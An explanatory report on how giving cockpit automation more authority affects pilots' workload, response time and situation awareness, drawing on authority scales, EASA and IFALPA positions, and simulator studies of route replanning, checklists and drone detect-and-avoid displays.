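# How Higher-Authority Automation Changes Pilots' Workload, Response Speed and Situation Awareness

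## What does it mean to give cockpit automation more authority?

Cockpit automation is equipment that does part of a pilot's work, whether gathering information, judging what it means, choosing what to do or moving the controls. A ground-proximity warning only alerts the pilot to danger, while an autopilot may fly the aircraft for hours. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, compare such devices by their authority, which means how far a system may go in selecting or carrying out an action and what the pilot must do to permit or stop it.

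The main argument for giving automation more authority is that it saves pilots time and effort. A computer can calculate an escape manoeuvre in a fraction of a second at any hour, and a pilot who only has to follow it has attention left for other things. However, a pilot who did not work out the manoeuvre may understand the situation less well, may not know the alternatives, and may be poorly placed to step in when the computer is wrong. Most of the experiments on the size of these effects measure workload, response time and situation awareness.

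### One conflict, six designs

Suppose an airliner is flying level at night. Another aircraft is climbing towards it from below and to the right, and the two will be dangerously close in about forty seconds unless somebody acts.

In the first design, a screen shows the pilot raw data, such as a symbol for the other aircraft and its altitude. The pilot has to notice the symbol, work out from its successive positions that the two paths cross, think of ways to avoid the other aircraft, pick one and fly it.

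A status message describes the situation and leaves the pilot to decide whether to climb, descend, turn or wait. For example, the other aircraft's symbol turns amber, a voice calls "traffic", and a number beside the symbol shows the computer's estimate of the seconds to closest approach.

Suggestive guidance also shows a range of acceptable or unacceptable actions. A red band might cover every rate of climb or descent that would bring the aircraft too close together. If a steep climb and a gentle descent both lie outside the red, the pilot can choose between them using information the computer doesn't have, such as the presence of a thunderstorm overhead.

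With a command message, also called directive guidance, the voice says "descend" and the display shows one descent rate to fly. Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners issues such commands, called resolution advisories. The computer cannot move the controls in this design, so if the pilot does nothing, the aircraft continues on its current path.

The fifth design acts unless the pilot cancels the action. For example, a message announces that the aircraft will start to descend in five seconds, and the pilot can press a button to stop it. In the sixth, the aircraft starts to descend without advance notice, and the pilot learns of the manoeuvre from a message or from the movement itself.

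The most visible change is from a command to a countdown, because a manoeuvre that required the pilot to act now happens unless the pilot stops it. A distracted pilot who ignores the countdown therefore gets the manoeuvre, whether it is right or wrong. The change from suggestive guidance to a command is easier to overlook because the pilot still makes the decision. But the display no longer shows the alternatives, so a pilot who wanted to compare them would have to work them out again in the few seconds available.

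### Stages and levels

The best-known scale of authority comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms. It graded the ways in which a person and a computer can divide a decision between them. The ten levels are listed below in the form that later research generally uses, alongside the six traffic designs.

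| Level | Division of the decision | Traffic design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help | Raw data; status message |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of alternatives | |
| 3 | The computer narrows the set to a few | Suggestive guidance |
| 4 | The computer suggests one | Command message |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | |
| 6 | The person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts | Action unless the pilot objects |
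| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | Action without asking |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person on request | |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it | |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person | |

Some designs don't fit the scale neatly. A red band that leaves many rates of climb open falls somewhere between levels 2 and 3, and "suggests" is a weak word for a collision-avoidance command that airline procedures require the pilot to follow. The first row has a more serious problem. Raw data and a status message are on the same level because the scale grades who decides, and the pilot decides in both designs. But pilots have to discover the conflict themselves from raw data, whereas a status message alerts them to it.

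Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, describe automation by stage as well as by level. Their model divides a task into four stages, based on the steps people use to process information, and each stage can have its own level of automation, from low to high.

- Information acquisition is the sensing and registering of data. At a low level, equipment might show all the traffic within range; at a higher level it highlights some aircraft, and higher still it hides those it classes as irrelevant.
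- Information analysis covers inference and prediction. Drawing a line ahead of each symbol to show its future path is a modest form. Reducing everything to one number, the seconds to closest approach, is a stronger one.
- Decision selection is the choice among alternatives, and the ten levels describe this stage best.
- Action implementation is the execution of the choice, by the pilot's hands or by the autopilot.

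In this model, the status message differs from raw data at the second stage, and the command differs from the status message at the third. The two designs that move the aircraft also automate the fourth stage. *What to Automate* (2013) makes the same distinction in slightly different terms. It defines the type of automation as the part of human information processing that the automation supports, and the level as how control is divided between the person and the machine.

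The stages can also be automated separately. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had twelve professional pilots fly a simulation in which they tracked, monitored and attacked targets. The attack had three steps: identifying the target, selecting a weapon and releasing it. If each step can be either manual or automatic, there are eight possible arrangements. Some of them have no obvious place on a single scale of automation, such as a system that identifies the target and releases the weapon but leaves the pilot to choose which weapon to use.

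Researchers often compare whole systems by their degree of automation, which is higher when a system automates later stages or has a higher level of automation within a stage. One system clearly ranks above another when it does everything the other does and more. The ranking is less clear between a traffic display that filters heavily but gives no advice and one that doesn't filter but suggests a turn. Most of the comparisons that matter for pilots are clear, and they matter because the drawbacks of automation seem to increase when it begins to select actions.

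### Authority is not capability or reliability

Capability is what a system can do when it works, reliability is how often it does that correctly, and authority is what its designers and the rules allow it to do. Any of the three can change without the others changing, so a system with more authority is not necessarily more advanced.

In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), for example, Eding Yi points out that an air taxi without a pilot on board may be able to calculate routes but have no settled authority to choose a new one when circumstances change in the air. Similarly, in the traffic conflict, a computer that displays a status message may already have calculated the best escape manoeuvre, and its designers may have chosen not to display it.

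Automation can also be given more authority than its reliability justifies. Boeing's MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, could push the nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor. When that sensor gave false readings, the software kept acting on them, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A status message based on the same readings would have been a nuisance, and perhaps a dangerous one, but it could not have moved the aircraft. How reliable a system needs to be therefore depends partly on how much authority it has. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers first consider how a given type and level of automation affects the human operator, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be.

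The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also distinguishes authority from the consequences of failure. The second issue of its concept paper on artificial intelligence, published in March 2024, defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. It addresses the consequences of failure on a separate scale of assurance levels, which set how much evidence of correct behaviour a developer must supply. EASA initially intended to accept no systems with components trained on labelled examples in the most critical categories, however little authority those systems had.

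### The European levels and the pilots' objection

EASA's concept paper also contains a present-day scale of authority, built on the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. The scale applies to systems that incorporate machine learning, so it does not cover conventional autopilots or today's collision-avoidance equipment. In the table, Levels 1A to 3B follow the 2024 issue. Level 0 comes from the description that EASA (2026) gave to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. That description otherwise keeps the same three broad levels.

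| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision | No grade given |
| 1A | Supports the user in gathering and analysing information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the user's decisions | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions automatically under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically under the user's supervision | Partial |
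| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

At both 2A and 2B, the user can intervene in every action. At 2A, the user can also check every decision, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. At 2B, the division can shift during the flight, and the system makes some decisions relatively independently. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the system manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim.

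None of this is binding yet. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. It took comments on the draft until 12 August. A separate proposal for binding rules dates from 10 November 2025. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on that proposal closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September. Meanwhile, developers are working on systems at the lower levels. FOR-DEC AI, a Kairós Aeroespacial product, was one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA ran in September. It helps crews organise information, compare options and spot uncertainty. Its makers stress that the pilot remains the decision-maker, and this description would put it at Level 1.

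If the traffic computer used machine learning, raw data and the status message would belong at level 1A. Suggestive guidance and the command message would both belong at 1B, with the user's authority marked "full" for each. These levels correctly describe who is legally and mechanically in charge. However, the scale does not mark the point where alternatives disappear from the display, so a regulator could not tell from the level alone whether a pilot had been choosing between options or following a command.

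Pilots' organisations have concentrated on the upper end. Two days after EASA's rule proposal, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out its view in *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), which covers any system that can move the flight controls or change thrust, with or without AI. IFALPA asks that pilots alone choose the level of automation, that they know the status of these systems at all times, and that they can immediately undo an automatic change of status that is wrong or unsafe. It also asks that they be able to disengage a malfunctioning system completely, and that taking over require no "exceptional skill, alertness, or strength". It wants manufacturers to install new systems of this kind only where they address a proven safety problem. African Pilot (2026) reported on a joint paper by IFALPA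 and the European Cockpit Association that accepts AI as a support tool but reserves command and final decisions for people.

Levels 1 and 2 can satisfy these demands, since the user can intervene in every action. Level 3A is difficult to reconcile with them, because its override covers selected decisions and applies when an alert occurs, whereas IFALPA wants pilots to be able to take full control whenever they wish. Level 3B allows no override. IFALPA would give pilots final authority despite the reasonable counterargument that automatic action is most valuable when the pilot is confused or slow, and that a confused pilot with an easy override can cancel the manoeuvre that would have saved the aircraft.

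The core of IFALPA's position does not apply to a command message, because the message neither moves a control surface nor changes thrust. An override helps only a pilot who has noticed what the system is doing, understands why it is wrong, and has the time and attention to act. Experimenters can measure these conditions, though imperfectly.

### Measuring the three outcomes

Workload is the demand that a task places on the pilot's limited mental and physical capacity. The usual way to measure it is to ask. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, has the pilot rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The pilot then goes through the fifteen possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. If *r* is the rating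 on a scale and *w* the number of times the pilot picked it, the overall score is

W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

Many experimenters skip the pairs and take the plain average. Either way, pilots usually give the ratings after the task, so the score can be moderate even if a pilot was overloaded for half a minute of a quiet hour.

A secondary task measures workload as it occurs. While flying, the pilot also does something simple, such as pressing a button at each tone. Slower or missed presses indicate that flying leaves little spare capacity. But the extra task adds work and can change the flying that the experimenter wanted to observe.

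Response time is the time from an alert or event to a specified pilot action. If a pilot hears "descend", moves the controls after two seconds and reaches the required rate of descent after six, both figures are response times, but a study that reports the first cannot be usefully compared with one that reports the second. Response time also does not measure option quality, which is how good the chosen action is compared with the others available at that moment. A descent begun within two seconds counts as fast even if a small climb would have been safer.

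Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in the situation, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. This definition follows the engineer Mica Endsley's, who also devised the standard test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions. In the traffic example, these might be how high the other aircraft is, whether it is a threat, and where it will be in thirty seconds. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's records. Because the displays are blank, SAGAT depends heavily on memory, and a pilot who doesn't remember the altitude but knows exactly where to look for it can lose points.

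Francis Durso and colleagues' Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible during questioning. The pilot first gets a prompt to accept a question when ready, and the delay before accepting is a rough sign of workload. A quick correct answer to the question indicates that the pilot either knew the fact or knew where to find it. But asking about another aircraft's altitude also draws the pilot's attention to that aircraft, so SPAM can create some of the awareness it is supposed to measure.

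## Does more authority reduce a pilot's workload?

Giving automation more authority usually reduces the pilot's workload, but by less than the list of tasks it takes over would suggest, and often not when the pilot is busiest. Automation that chooses and carries out an action spares the pilot from deciding and acting. But it also adds work, because the pilot has to tell it what to do, watch it, check what it proposes, and recover the situation if it does the wrong thing or stops.

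### What automation removes and what it adds

In the traffic conflict, a pilot with raw data spends most of the effort on finding the conflict and choosing a way out. The command "descend" leaves the pilot only the flying, and the countdown removes even that. But a careful pilot will still want to check that a descent is safe by finding the other aircraft on the display, looking for anything below, and comparing the result with the manoeuvre the computer has chosen. This is much of the original work, and the countdown allows five seconds for it. A pilot who trusts the computer skips these checks. The same equipment can therefore save one pilot a lot of work and another very little, and a workload rating may be low partly because the pilot no longer makes the checks.

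As a rough sum,

change in workload = (instructing + monitoring + checking + recovering) − (deciding + acting),

where the second bracket contains only the work that the automation takes away. Real workload doesn't add up this neatly, because two tasks that both need the pilot's eyes interfere with each other more than a visual task and a spoken one. Even developers who predict workload for a living are unsure about this. The EU-funded DARWIN project has software that forecasts the load on a pilot along a planned route, and its progress report, CORDIS's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN*, lists multitasking and the cost of switching between unrelated tasks as matters that still need research.

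Giving automation more authority is likely to add more work than it removes when the job is small, because instructing the equipment can take longer than doing the job. For example, a pilot might program a slight turn that would have taken a second by hand. A plan that keeps changing also adds work, since the pilot has to enter each change. Checking takes more effort when the display shows what the equipment is doing but not why, or when a mistake would be so serious that the pilot has to verify every step.

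Pilots rarely have to recover from a problem with the automation, so recovery barely affects their average workload. For example, a pilot's workload might be a steady 40 out of 100 during an hour of manual flight. With automation, it might be 20 for 58 minutes and 90 for the two minutes the pilot spends working out why the aircraft is turning and taking over. The average would fall from 40 to about 22, but the peak would more than double. Manual flying also has peaks, but automation tends to reduce workload most in cruise, when there is already little to do, and to require the most work from the pilot when a runway changes or something breaks. A single workload rating after the flight could easily fail to reflect the two minutes that matter for safety.

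### Replanning a route with more and less help

Some of the clearest measurements of reduced workload come from route planning. In *Effects of Modes of Cockpit Automation on Pilot Performance and Workload* (Gil, Kaber and colleagues, 2012), thirteen pilots flew simulated arrivals at Reno-Tahoe International Airport, where the terrain rises about 6,000 feet above the field. The analysis used data from twelve of them. Each flight began with a proposed route that the pilot had to reject because it ran into a storm or used too much fuel. Before reaching a set point, the pilot then had to find an acceptable route, get it cleared by air traffic control, and load it into the flight management system, the computer that stores the route.

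The researchers compared three levels of automation and made trials easier or harder by varying the aircraft's starting distance from that point.

| Automation | What the computer did | What the pilot did | Distance allowed, easier / harder trials (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Showed the available waypoints | Chose waypoints, calculated fuel, typed in the route | 80 / 60 |
| Intermediate | Offered several complete routes, with fuel use for each segment | Checked the fuel, chose a route and loaded it | 27 / 20 |
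| High | Proposed one route that met the limits and loaded it once the pilot agreed | Verified the route, confirmed it and pressed a button to activate it | 13 / 10 |

Workload fell as the level of automation rose. Pilots' heart rates rose further above their resting level with low automation than with high. Their ratings on the modified Cooper-Harper scale, which leads a pilot through a series of questions to a single score, differed between all three levels. The task also took the least time overall with high automation, partly because the pilots had less to type, as Gil and colleagues acknowledge. But the heart-rate difference appeared while the pilots were deciding on a route, and there was no significant difference while they were programming it. This suggests that much of the reduction in workload came from having less to work out.

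In the harder trials, pilots with high automation were the least likely to finish replanning in time, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers attributed this mainly to the deadlines they had set. They had relied on an experienced military transport pilot to judge how much distance pilots needed at each automation level, and as a result pilots with high automation had a sixth of the distance given to those with low automation. The line pilots in the experiment had little training on the new tool and could not always work that fast.

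The experiment shows how the time saved by high automation can disappear, but not that high automation makes pilots worse at replanning. If an airline or an air traffic service responds to the saving by expecting pilots to decide later, they have less work but no more room for error. The workload measures did not detect this pressure either, because shortening the distance made pilots with high automation fail more often but had no significant effect on heart rate or the ratings.

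An earlier simulation by the same group, from 2009, also had mixed results. According to Gil and colleagues, pilots who used the flight management system before a late runway change had lower workload, on both objective and subjective measures, than those who used less automation. But they were also more likely to forget critical procedures and to make errors in controlling the flight path. Gil and colleagues caution that in some of the experiments in this line of research, the higher levels of automation also had simpler, more usable interfaces, which may explain part of the reduction in workload.

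### Who should avoid the other aircraft?

In those experiments, automation took over work that pilots would otherwise have done by hand. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tried something different, and changed who was responsible for the work. Ligda, Dao and colleagues, in *Impact of Conflict Avoidance Responsibility Allocation on Pilot Workload*, had eight airline-rated pilots fly arrivals into Louisville, Kentucky, in simulated flights of about eighty minutes. The pilots had to stay a set interval behind another aircraft and steer around storms. Two former air traffic controllers also took part. The responsibility for avoiding conflicts with other traffic changed from day to day:

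- With pilots primarily responsible, they had to solve 75% of the potential conflicts and the controllers the rest. The pilots had displays that detected conflicts and helped them find a way out.
- With controllers primarily responsible, the controllers had to solve 75% and an automatic resolver the rest. The pilots kept their detection and resolution tools but were not responsible for any conflicts.
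- With automation primarily responsible, the resolver had to solve 75% and the controllers the rest. The pilots lost their conflict-detection tools, although they could still review each new route before flying it.

The researchers expected workload to be highest when the pilots were responsible. They measured it with a modified form of the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique, in which people rate their workload at intervals while they work. A prompt appeared every three minutes and, as in SPAM, the pilot had to accept it before seeing the question. Four times in each flight, the question was about workload, which the pilot rated from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The pilots also rated each part of the job after landing.

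| Average for each condition | Pilots responsible | Controllers responsible | Automation responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before accepting a workload question (seconds) | 4.47 | 5.42 | 6.18 |
| Workload rating during the flight | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Workload questions with no response within a minute | 3.3% | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| Rating after the flight: spacing en route | 1.69 | 1.78 | 2.14 |
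| Rating after the flight: avoiding weather | 1.54 | 1.75 | 1.92 |
| Rating after the flight: continuous descent | 1.74 | 1.61 | 2.26 |
| Rating after the flight: spacing on arrival | 1.85 | 2.11 | 2.29 |

Every row is highest when automation was responsible, and most are lowest when the pilots were responsible. Only the difference between controllers and automation in the ratings of the continuous descent was statistically significant. With eight pilots, the other differences could be due to chance. Each arrangement was also tested on a separate day, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

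Ligda and colleagues conclude that workload comes more from the effort to gain situation awareness than from responsibility for avoiding conflicts. That is plausible, but the condition with automation responsible also removed the pilots' conflict alerts, so pilots who wanted to know whether a new route was safe had to judge the traffic themselves. A fairer test of authority would have kept the alerts. The comparison between pilot and controller responsibility is cleaner because pilots had conflict tools in both conditions, and removing their responsibility did not clearly reduce their workload. Pilots who can see a conflict on the display are likely to monitor it regardless of who has to resolve it.

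The study's average ratings also hide peaks in workload. Ratings during the flight were mostly 1 or 2, but they rose through the descent and were highest on the approach, where pilots had to meet altitude and speed limits at successive waypoints while keeping their spacing. Moving the responsibility for traffic conflicts did not remove that work. Yet when the researchers asked after landing about peak workload, the pilots answered "not applicable" 67% of the time.

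### A checklist on a countdown

Pilots of both the Reno and the Louisville flights could review a new route before it took effect. *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant with more authority, which acted unless the pilot stopped it. At Cranfield University in Britain, four professional pilots each flew a simulated Airbus A330 alone, as if the other pilot were incapacitated. In cruise, the oil in the left engine overheated, and the assistant began to work through the engine-shutdown checklist. It showed a countdown of five to ten seconds before each action, and the pilot could interrupt it. It left some critical items to the pilot, such as moving the fuel switch to "off". Some scenarios added a voice that described the actions or a throttle lever that moved by itself.

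The evidence consists of interviews of about twenty minutes after each scenario. The researchers did not measure workload, so the interviews can show what saved the pilots effort and what required more, but not whether their workload rose or fell overall.

The pilots generally appreciated the help, since a pilot flying alone has to both fly and run the checklist, tasks that a normal crew splits between two people. But watching the assistant took up much of the attention it was supposed to free. One pilot said that keeping track of the computer took so much mental capacity that they felt unable to fly the aircraft properly. The same pilot complained of having to pick up a half-finished checklist without knowing where to step in. Another saw a countdown reach zero, waited for something to happen, and only then realised that they had to do the item themselves.

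Checking the assistant's actions was even harder. Two pilots confirm a critical switch with each other before either moves it, because shutting down the wrong engine could be disastrous. The assistant had no such step, and a pilot who disagreed with one action could prevent it only by switching the whole system off. The pilots also wanted to deal with the loss of thrust, plan a descent and talk to air traffic control before securing the engine, but the assistant followed a different order. It shut down the faulty engine without first setting the remaining one to maximum continuous thrust, and the aircraft drifted from its assigned altitude. The pilot then had to manage a descent as well as watch the checklist.

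Pilots had helped to choose the countdown intervals in workshops, but in the simulator they found them too short to understand an action and its consequences. One pilot pointed out that a longer countdown leads the pilot to watch it and neglect almost everything else. The pilots also suggested a button to start the automation when they were ready, which seems better than a longer countdown. It adds one small instruction but removes the deadline, so the pilot can finish urgent work before turning to the checklist.

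These impressions come from four people using a low-fidelity prototype, and the researchers say the scenario was less urgent than the assistant's pace implied. But they chose a situation in which help would be most valuable. In *From Crewed to Single-Pilot Operations*, Faulhaber had fourteen pilots fly short approaches in an A320 simulator, with and without a second pilot, and found signs that workload would be a problem mostly in abnormal situations.

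### Larger studies with few published results

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has run larger tests of digital assistants but has published few findings so far. From 29 September to 30 October 2025, 21 commercial pilots flew its simulator with AIR-DA, an assistant that Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed for the EU-funded JARVIS project. On the ground, according to DLR (2025), AIR-DA followed the pilots' radio exchanges with air traffic control and helped them with instructions and clearances. It also supported their decisions in cruise and helped them prepare for landing. Each pilot flew the same three situations with and without the assistant, while researchers recorded eye movements, decisions, workload and situation awareness.

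That design could show whether the assistant saves work overall. However, DLR's announcement came before the analysis. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research-information service, also describes the evaluation as still under way. The project's CORDIS page has since listed validation reports for all three of its "solutions".

The DARWIN project has made a stronger claim on less evidence. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) describes four flights in a light aircraft with four test pilots, who acted out emergencies such as drowsiness and a passenger's illness. DLR's project summary, *DARWIN*, states that the trials confirm that the system can reduce workload, but gives no figures. In the United States, 24 Air Force test-pilot students flew a Learjet with and without an AI copilot,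 according to FlightGlobal. Stanford University (2026) reported in January that researchers were still analysing the results.

Another DARWIN experiment bears more directly on authority, because it compared two levels of automation in the same device. In June and July 2025, 19 commercial pilots tested a "teaming display", which shows the current tasks and whether the pilot or the automation should do each one. It can also reassign tasks based on how well the pilot is performing, a form of adaptive automation. According to DLR (2025), pilots using the less automated version had to approve each reassignment and chose between several solutions to a problem. In the more automated version, reassignments took effect without approval, and the display offered one solution to accept or reject.

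The version with more automation should save pilots the effort of approving and comparing. It could also leave them unsure which tasks are theirs, as happened with the Cranfield checklist. DLR reports from its initial results that the display can support a pilot flying alone, but it gives no workload figures for either version.

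## Does more authority make the response faster?

Pilots usually respond faster when a message leaves them less to decide. In simulated traffic conflicts, better guidance has saved about two to fourteen seconds, though part of that saving comes from controls that are quicker to use. Automation that acts by itself can act later than a pilot would, or slow the pilot's reactions to other things.

### Where the seconds go

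Response time has five parts. The pilot notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, chooses an action, and enters it by moving the controls or setting the autopilot. The aircraft then takes a few seconds to change its path. The table shows how long each part takes in the night-time traffic conflict, in which the pilot has about forty seconds. All the numbers are invented to illustrate which part each design shortens.

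| Design (invented times, in seconds) | Notice | Understand | Choose | Enter | Countdown | Aircraft responds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 12 | 6 | 8 | 3 | – | 5 | 34 |
| Status message | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | – | 5 | 22 |
| Suggestive guidance | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | – | 5 | 17 |
| Command message | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | – | 5 | 12 |
| Command already loaded into the autopilot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 5 | 10 |
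| Action unless the pilot cancels | – | – | – | – | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Action without asking | – | – | – | – | – | 5 | 5 |

The status message saves the most time, twelve seconds, without recommending anything, because a pilot with only raw data may not look at the right symbol for some time. Suggestive guidance saves another five seconds, mostly in choosing what to do, since the pilot no longer has to work out which rates of climb are safe. A command saves five more. If the computer also loads the descent into the autopilot, the pilot only has to press a button, and entering the action takes one second instead of three. That last saving comes from the controls, and a designer could get a similar one by making the autopilot quicker to set.

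The countdown saves time only when the pilot is slow or distracted, because it is no faster than a preloaded command that the pilot accepts at once.

In practice, pilots don't finish one part of the response before starting the next. They may open the autopilot settings while still deciding, or stop to call air traffic control. Experimenters can therefore time pilots' actions but have to infer when a pilot decided what to do.

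### Timing remote pilots

Some of the most detailed measurements come from pilots who fly drones from the ground. American rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, but a remote pilot cannot look out of a cockpit window. A detect-and-avoid system makes up for this with sensors, software that predicts conflicts, and a traffic display. It helps the pilot stay "well clear" of other traffic, which means keeping a larger margin than is needed to avoid a collision.

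In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues had twelve military pilots fly a simulated MQ-9 Reaper with basic and advanced displays. The basic display showed other aircraft and gave alerts. The advanced display added one recommended manoeuvre, such as "Fly Heading 122", and tools for testing other headings and altitudes. NASA (2016) classes the recommendation as directive and the tools as suggestive, so the experiment tested directive and suggestive guidance together.

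The researchers recorded when the alert appeared and when the pilot called the controller, first used the controls, and sent the first and final manoeuvres to the aircraft. Pilots took an average of 22.12 seconds from first using the controls to sending the final manoeuvre with the basic display, and 13.18 seconds with the advanced one. But the advanced display did not significantly change how soon they first used the controls. Fern and colleagues infer that pilots did much of their choosing after they had opened the controls.

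The paper reports that total response time, from the alert to the final manoeuvre, fell by 13.79 seconds, or 33%. But its printed averages, 41.77 and 33.98 seconds, differ by only 7.79 seconds. The second is probably a misprint for 27.98, which would match both the 13.79 seconds and the 33%. Pilot and aircraft had about 70 seconds between the first alert and a loss of well clear, so a reduction of either size would be useful.

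Rorie and Fern (2015), in *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots*, tested features of the advanced display separately and together to find out where the gain came from. Nine drone pilots each flew with four displays. The first gave only information and alerts. The second added a planner, which predicted whether a heading or altitude the pilot proposed would be safe. The third replaced the planner with a single recommended manoeuvre, and the fourth had both. This is the clearest test of a command among the detect-and-avoid experiments described here, although the pilots could reject the recommendation and followed it only 70% of the time.

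| Display | Alert to first use of the controls (seconds) | Alert to calling the controller (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 7.83 | 13.68 |
| Planner | 7.14 | 13.61 |
| Command | 9.45 | 12.01 |
| Planner and command | 6.87 | 14.89 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so there is no sign that the command helped pilots notice the conflict or start responding sooner. Once they had started, the command cut the time from first using the controls to sending a manoeuvre by 46% to 70%, according to Rorie and Fern. Total response time fell by 33%, but with only nine pilots the differences between displays could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Pilots took longest overall with the planner alone, apparently because they spent time testing options.

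With all four displays, pilots also took about half as long to respond as in the earlier experiment. Rorie and Fern attribute this to better alert criteria and simpler training, neither of which gives the automation more authority.

### Faster responses from suggestions alone

Later experiments dropped the command and tested only suggestions. In *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016) had sixteen military drone pilots use an information-only display, a planner, and two designs with coloured bands. The bands marked the headings and altitudes that would bring the aircraft too close to other traffic. One design used the same yellow for every level of danger, and the other varied the colour and pattern by level.

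Pilots sent a manoeuvre to the aircraft sooner with either kind of band than with the planner or with information only. The planner slowed them by no more than three to five seconds on average compared with the bands, although it could provide much the same information. Monk and Roberts collected the same pilots' opinions in *UAS Pilot Evaluations of Suggestive Guidance on Detect-and-Avoid Displays*. The planner's guidance disappeared five seconds after the pilot activated it, and the pilots rated the planner display harder to use than the one with no guidance (2.88 against 3.88 out of 5).

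The bands may also have prepared pilots before an alert sounded. Mueller and colleagues describe pilots watching a red band grow towards their current heading and being ready to turn when the warning came. A command that appears only with the alert does not prepare pilots in this way. When the warning time was under ten seconds, pilots lost well clear in 73% of encounters with the information-only display and in 45% with the other three displays.

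The quicker responses also came with fewer losses of well clear. Counting only the losses that the researchers considered the pilot's responsibility, pilots lost well clear in just under 20% of encounters when they had information only, about 10% with the planner, and 6% and 4% with the two kinds of band.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran a larger comparison, also without a command. Williams, Caddigan and Zingale (2018), in *UAS Pilot Traffic Avoidance Maneuver Preferences, Response Times, and ATC Interaction Decisions*, analysed the responses of 32 pilots, half of them drone pilots and half pilots of conventional aircraft. All of them used four displays:

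- a basic display with traffic information and alerts;
- the same display with dots that marked where the two aircraft would be at their closest;
- the same display with a shaded area to stay out of;
- the same display with bands over unsafe headings, altitudes and speeds.

Half the pilots flew from a Predator control station and half from an ICOMC2 station. Response time ran from the first alert until the aircraft began to manoeuvre.

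| Display | All pilots (seconds) | Predator station (seconds) | ICOMC2 station (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20.07 | 18.39 | 21.74 |
| Closest point | 19.53 | 16.18 | 22.88 |
| Avoidance area | 16.61 | 13.17 | 20.05 |
| Bands | 17.61 | 16.55 | 18.68 |

The avoidance area saved about three and a half seconds compared with the basic display, and the bands saved about two and a half. The closest-point display made no significant difference. It is more like a status message because it predicts the conflict in more detail but leaves the pilot to work out which paths are safe. This fits the idea that the other two displays saved time mostly by helping pilots choose faster.

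The evidence for the bands is weaker than for the avoidance area. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which assumes that bands could only speed pilots up, and a two-sided test gives about 0.08. But the times are close to the averages of 18.78 and 20.9 seconds that Williams and colleagues quote for two kinds of band in NASA's simulations. *An Investigation of Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System* (Williams, 2017) reports that bands and avoidance areas also made pilots in the same FAA experiment less likely to lose well clear than the basic display did.

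These times do not show how soon the aircraft was out of danger. Pilots chose to turn, rather than climb, descend or change speed, in about 40% of encounters with the basic display, 54% with bands and 57% with avoidance areas. Earlier research cited by Williams and colleagues found that vertical manoeuvres, especially descents, take effect sooner than turns. A display that gets pilots to act two seconds earlier could therefore save less than two seconds overall if it also leads them to choose a manoeuvre that takes longer to work.

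### Guidance or controls?

The FAA results also show that response time can depend heavily on the control station. Across the four displays, pilots took an average of 16.05 seconds to respond at the Predator station and 20.88 seconds at the ICOMC2 station. That difference of almost five seconds is about twice the time saved by the bands. The controls may not account for all of it, because different pilots used each station and the ICOMC2 aircraft was slower. But Williams and colleagues report that entering a manoeuvre took longer on the ICOMC2, even though the Predator station was more complex.

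In Rorie and Fern's experiment, the recommended manoeuvre appeared already loaded into the autopilot controls, so a pilot who agreed with it only had to send it. A pilot with the information-only display had to think of a manoeuvre and enter it. Rorie and Fern say pilots likely responded faster both because they were given a single solution and because it was preloaded, but the experiment's design cannot separate the two effects.

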